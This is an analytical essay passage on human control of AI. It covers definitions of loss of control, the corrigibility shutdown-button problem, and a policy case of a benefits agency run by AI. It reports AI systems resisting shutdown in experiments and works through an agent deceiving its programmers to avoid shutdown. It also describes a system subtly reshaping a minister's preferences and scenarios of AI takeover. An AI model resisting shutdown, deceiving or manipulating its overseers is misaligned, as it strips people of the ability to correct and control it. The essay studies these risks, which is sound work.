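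Tracking depends on which reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. The agency might meet the minister's target of deciding every claim within a week but fail to keep people out of poverty, which was the target's purpose. The paper also discusses the view that the system should respond to reasons that are actually good, not merely to whatever motivates the person in charge. That would exclude a cruel dictator's orders, but somebody has to decide which reasons are good, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) accepts that tracking is not value-neutral.

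Critics also call the idea of meaningful human control vague. *Meaningful human command* (2023) describes the term as contentious because so much depends on what "meaningful" and "control" mean, and mentions the question of why "control" needs an adjective. The adjective does exclude merely pressing a button. But two governments can both endorse meaningful human control while one requires a person to approve every strike and the other only the weapon's design.

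### What would count as losing control?

Loss of control might be easier to define than control, although Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus when they reviewed existing definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Some definitions require superintelligence and others only a sufficiently capable machine, and some refer to oversight rather than control. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible.

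These differences would affect any trigger based on "loss of control". A bill in the US Senate applies the term when an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, which might include ordinary software faults. A government using that definition could end up declaring a loss of control frequently. If it instead waited until control could not be regained, it would declare one too late to act.

Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. This scale would help officials set priorities, but it measures damage rather than who makes decisions, so the benefits agency might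 not appear on it. Because gradual disempowerment is so uncertain, they also leave it out, and a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing has no clear place on the scale.

Other definitions cover such cases. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or strong trust. The minister's case is passive loss, even though her trust has been justified so far.

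*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines people's control as their ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For instance, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence might be unable to reach sound verdicts.

Under this definition, the minister is in control if she still chooses the agency's goals and the agency achieves them. A drawback is that the paper leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goals. If AI systems took over most of politics and people confined themselves to goals they could still achieve, such as running local festivals, they might appear to be in control again.

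### Building a system that accepts correction

AI theorists have tried to make one small part of control precise, which is whether a system would let people switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They study an agent with a shutdown button, which should meet five requirements:

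1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the pressing.
3. It does not try to bring the pressing about.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal task as well as it can.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its normal task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth c points, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can give up 1 point of its task reward to cut that chance to 10 per cent by deceiving its programmers. The expected reward is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c for deception and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c for honesty, so the agent does better by deceiving them if c is less than 7.75. If it can also give up 1 point to raise the chance to 90 per cent, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, it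 does better than by being honest if c is more than 10.25.

Any value in between works here. But the range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating people, and if it loses nothing, only c = 10 works. The agent is then indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but it also has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid building helpers that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five requirements, and they described the problem as "wide-open".

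*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents another approach, in which the system takes into account that its estimate of what a person wants may be wrong. It then has a reason to let her switch it off, because her choice is evidence of what she wants. But Carey and Everitt note that such a system may ignore her instructions if she often makes mistakes or if it starts with false assumptions about what she wants.

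More recent results are mixed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of situations, no single reward function can meet all five requirements. It therefore proposes using several ranked objectives, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety objectives. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the requirements, and an extension for the remaining one, which concerns building other agents.

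Carey and Everitt's own definition has three parts. The system must stop when the minister tells it to. It must also ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she would tell it to stop whenever stopping would be better. And stopping must do no harm. The benefits agency fails this last condition if millions of people would go hungry without it. The minister would then be right never to stop it, which means a system can escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

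They prove that any system meeting all three conditions does people no harm on average. But their method for building one requires knowing what is truly good for the people involved, and anyone who knew that could program the system to do it directly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that worries about AI resisting shutdown need more assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. In the largest experiment he discusses, researchers gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When told to allow it, two of them did so almost every time, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Another team found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated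 their resistance.

Thorstad is right that we can learn little about catastrophes from a maths test, and these models date from 2025. Still, an institution needs to know how its systems will behave when instructions are unclear, as they are likely to be in a crisis. This research also doesn't address who should control the button, so a system could satisfy all five requirements while serving a dictator.

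### Has any generation controlled the next?

The economist Robin Hanson objects on more basic grounds that no generation has controlled what its successors came to value. Values have always changed, mostly through competition and accident rather than careful reflection. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* suggests that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern gender equality and lack of religion. *The future of values* adds that if change continues as it has for thousands of years, our distant descendants will seem as strange to us as we would to our distant ancestors. Anyone who demands that this generation control the future therefore has to explain why it deserves a power that no earlier generation had.

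Hanson extends the argument to AI. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and says natural selection favours instincts to support descendants, even very different ones. This appeal to evolution is weak because AI systems inherit human writing and ideas but not genes, and in any case people have no duty to want what natural selection favours.

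His historical point is stronger, but there are several replies to it. One is that human values have changed within limits set by a shared biology, and AI systems need not have those limits. A contributor to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* answers on Hanson's behalf that Hanson expects AI systems to start out fairly human-like and to keep many human traits. That may be true of systems trained on human writing, but it is a prediction, and people could reasonably want evidence before relying on it.

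Another reply is that a takeover by AI may not resemble one generation succeeding another. Parents die before most of the changes they would have hated, and they help raise the people who make those changes. If technology advanced ten times faster, someone with fifty years left to live could see five centuries of change. In wanting some control over that change, she would be asking for a say in her own life, not her great-grandchildren's. Living people could also object to being killed or dispossessed by AI systems without claiming any right to govern the future.

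One could also accept Hanson's history and conclude the opposite, that if uncontrolled change has often gone badly, people who can now influence it may have a reason to do so. But fixing values permanently would take control away from future citizens. Hanson's objection is therefore a strong one against promising that our successors will share our values, but it hardly applies to promising that a licensing board will keep its powers for ten years.

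### When the system shapes what people want

Outcomes can come to match people's wishes either because the outcomes improve or because the wishes change. Suppose the benefits system also writes the minister's briefings. It decides claims quickly but is poor at finding people who never apply. Its briefings emphasise waiting times, and after five years she thinks waiting times are what matters. The agency now does exactly what she wants because her priorities have changed. Nobody lied to her, and the system may have aimed only to write briefings she rated highly.

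All three definitions of control could fail to rule this out. She keeps her veto but no longer wants to use it, outcomes match her wishes, and she understands and endorses the policy. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap in their definition. A system that meets their definition could still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions on matters other than shutdown. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

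Controllers can't be shielded from all influence. Newspapers, teachers and civil servants have always shaped what ministers want, and good advice is supposed to change minds. A designer could instead compare people who receive different advice. The agency might randomly assign half of a parliamentary committee to be briefed by its own system and the other half by human analysts. If the two halves wanted the same things at first and different things two years later, the briefings would probably have influenced them. The experiment wouldn't show which half had better judgement, but it would give the committee grounds to look for the reason. It would become impractical if every analyst relied on the same AI system.

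### Narrower goals

More than a decade ago, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems, that many problems about the singularity had "not yet been stated with mathematical precision". He asked which were "irreparably confused" and which only lacked an insight. He also asked whether an AI system should consider the values of all humans or only some, and why only humans. He was hopeful because mathematicians had made other vague ideas precise, as Claude Shannon did with information.

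That hope has partly come true for shutdown, which researchers can now define well enough to prove theorems about. But people may still disagree about whose values count, even if they understand the question perfectly. Answering it takes a political decision, which a guarantee can record but not replace.

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that absolute control over AI development is unachievable and perhaps undesirable. He sees governing as mostly setting rules and creating incentives, and thinks it should aim for "a modicum of order". He proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that joined voluntarily would be protected in return from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

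This fills in more of the guarantee form than "human control" does. The government controls the certifying bodies, which control the safety practices of the companies that join. But "a modicum" specifies neither a period nor a probability. A careless company could also choose not to join, and then its main restraint would be the threat of lawsuits, which is weak against harms too large for the company ever to pay for.

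Another possibility, which Thorstad examines, is to require shutdown only when an AI system's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. This requirement is narrower, but it may not be easier to meet, since somebody has to recognise those circumstances in time. A system that stopped whenever the right person asked would be simpler to build.

Reversibility for a fixed period looks more promising. Parliament could promise that, for five years, it will be able to take back any power it gives to an AI system within 90 days, without interrupting essential services. This promise specifies who stays in control, of what and for how long, and inspectors could test it with drills.

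The cost to the benefits agency depends on the design. If a caseworker can decide 2,000 claims a year, replacing the system at once would take 1,000 caseworkers. But if only a tenth of claims were new and the agency could continue all other payments unchanged for 90 days, it would need to keep only 100 trained caseworkers while it recruited the rest. This arrangement would also meet, or nearly meet, Carey and Everitt's requirement that stopping do no harm.

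Parliament would take its power back only if its members wanted to, and they might never want to if AI systems had shaped their wishes. The delegation could therefore expire each year unless parliament renewed it after hearing from people who had not used the system to prepare their evidence. This would give present citizens a regular chance to object and leave future citizens an agency they could still change.

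The promise would give people abroad no say, and it would not cover everything that matters. Parliament can take back the authority to decide claims, but it can't undo the harm to somebody who lost her home after a wrong refusal. And 90 days would be too long to wait if an AI system copied itself or helped somebody build a weapon.
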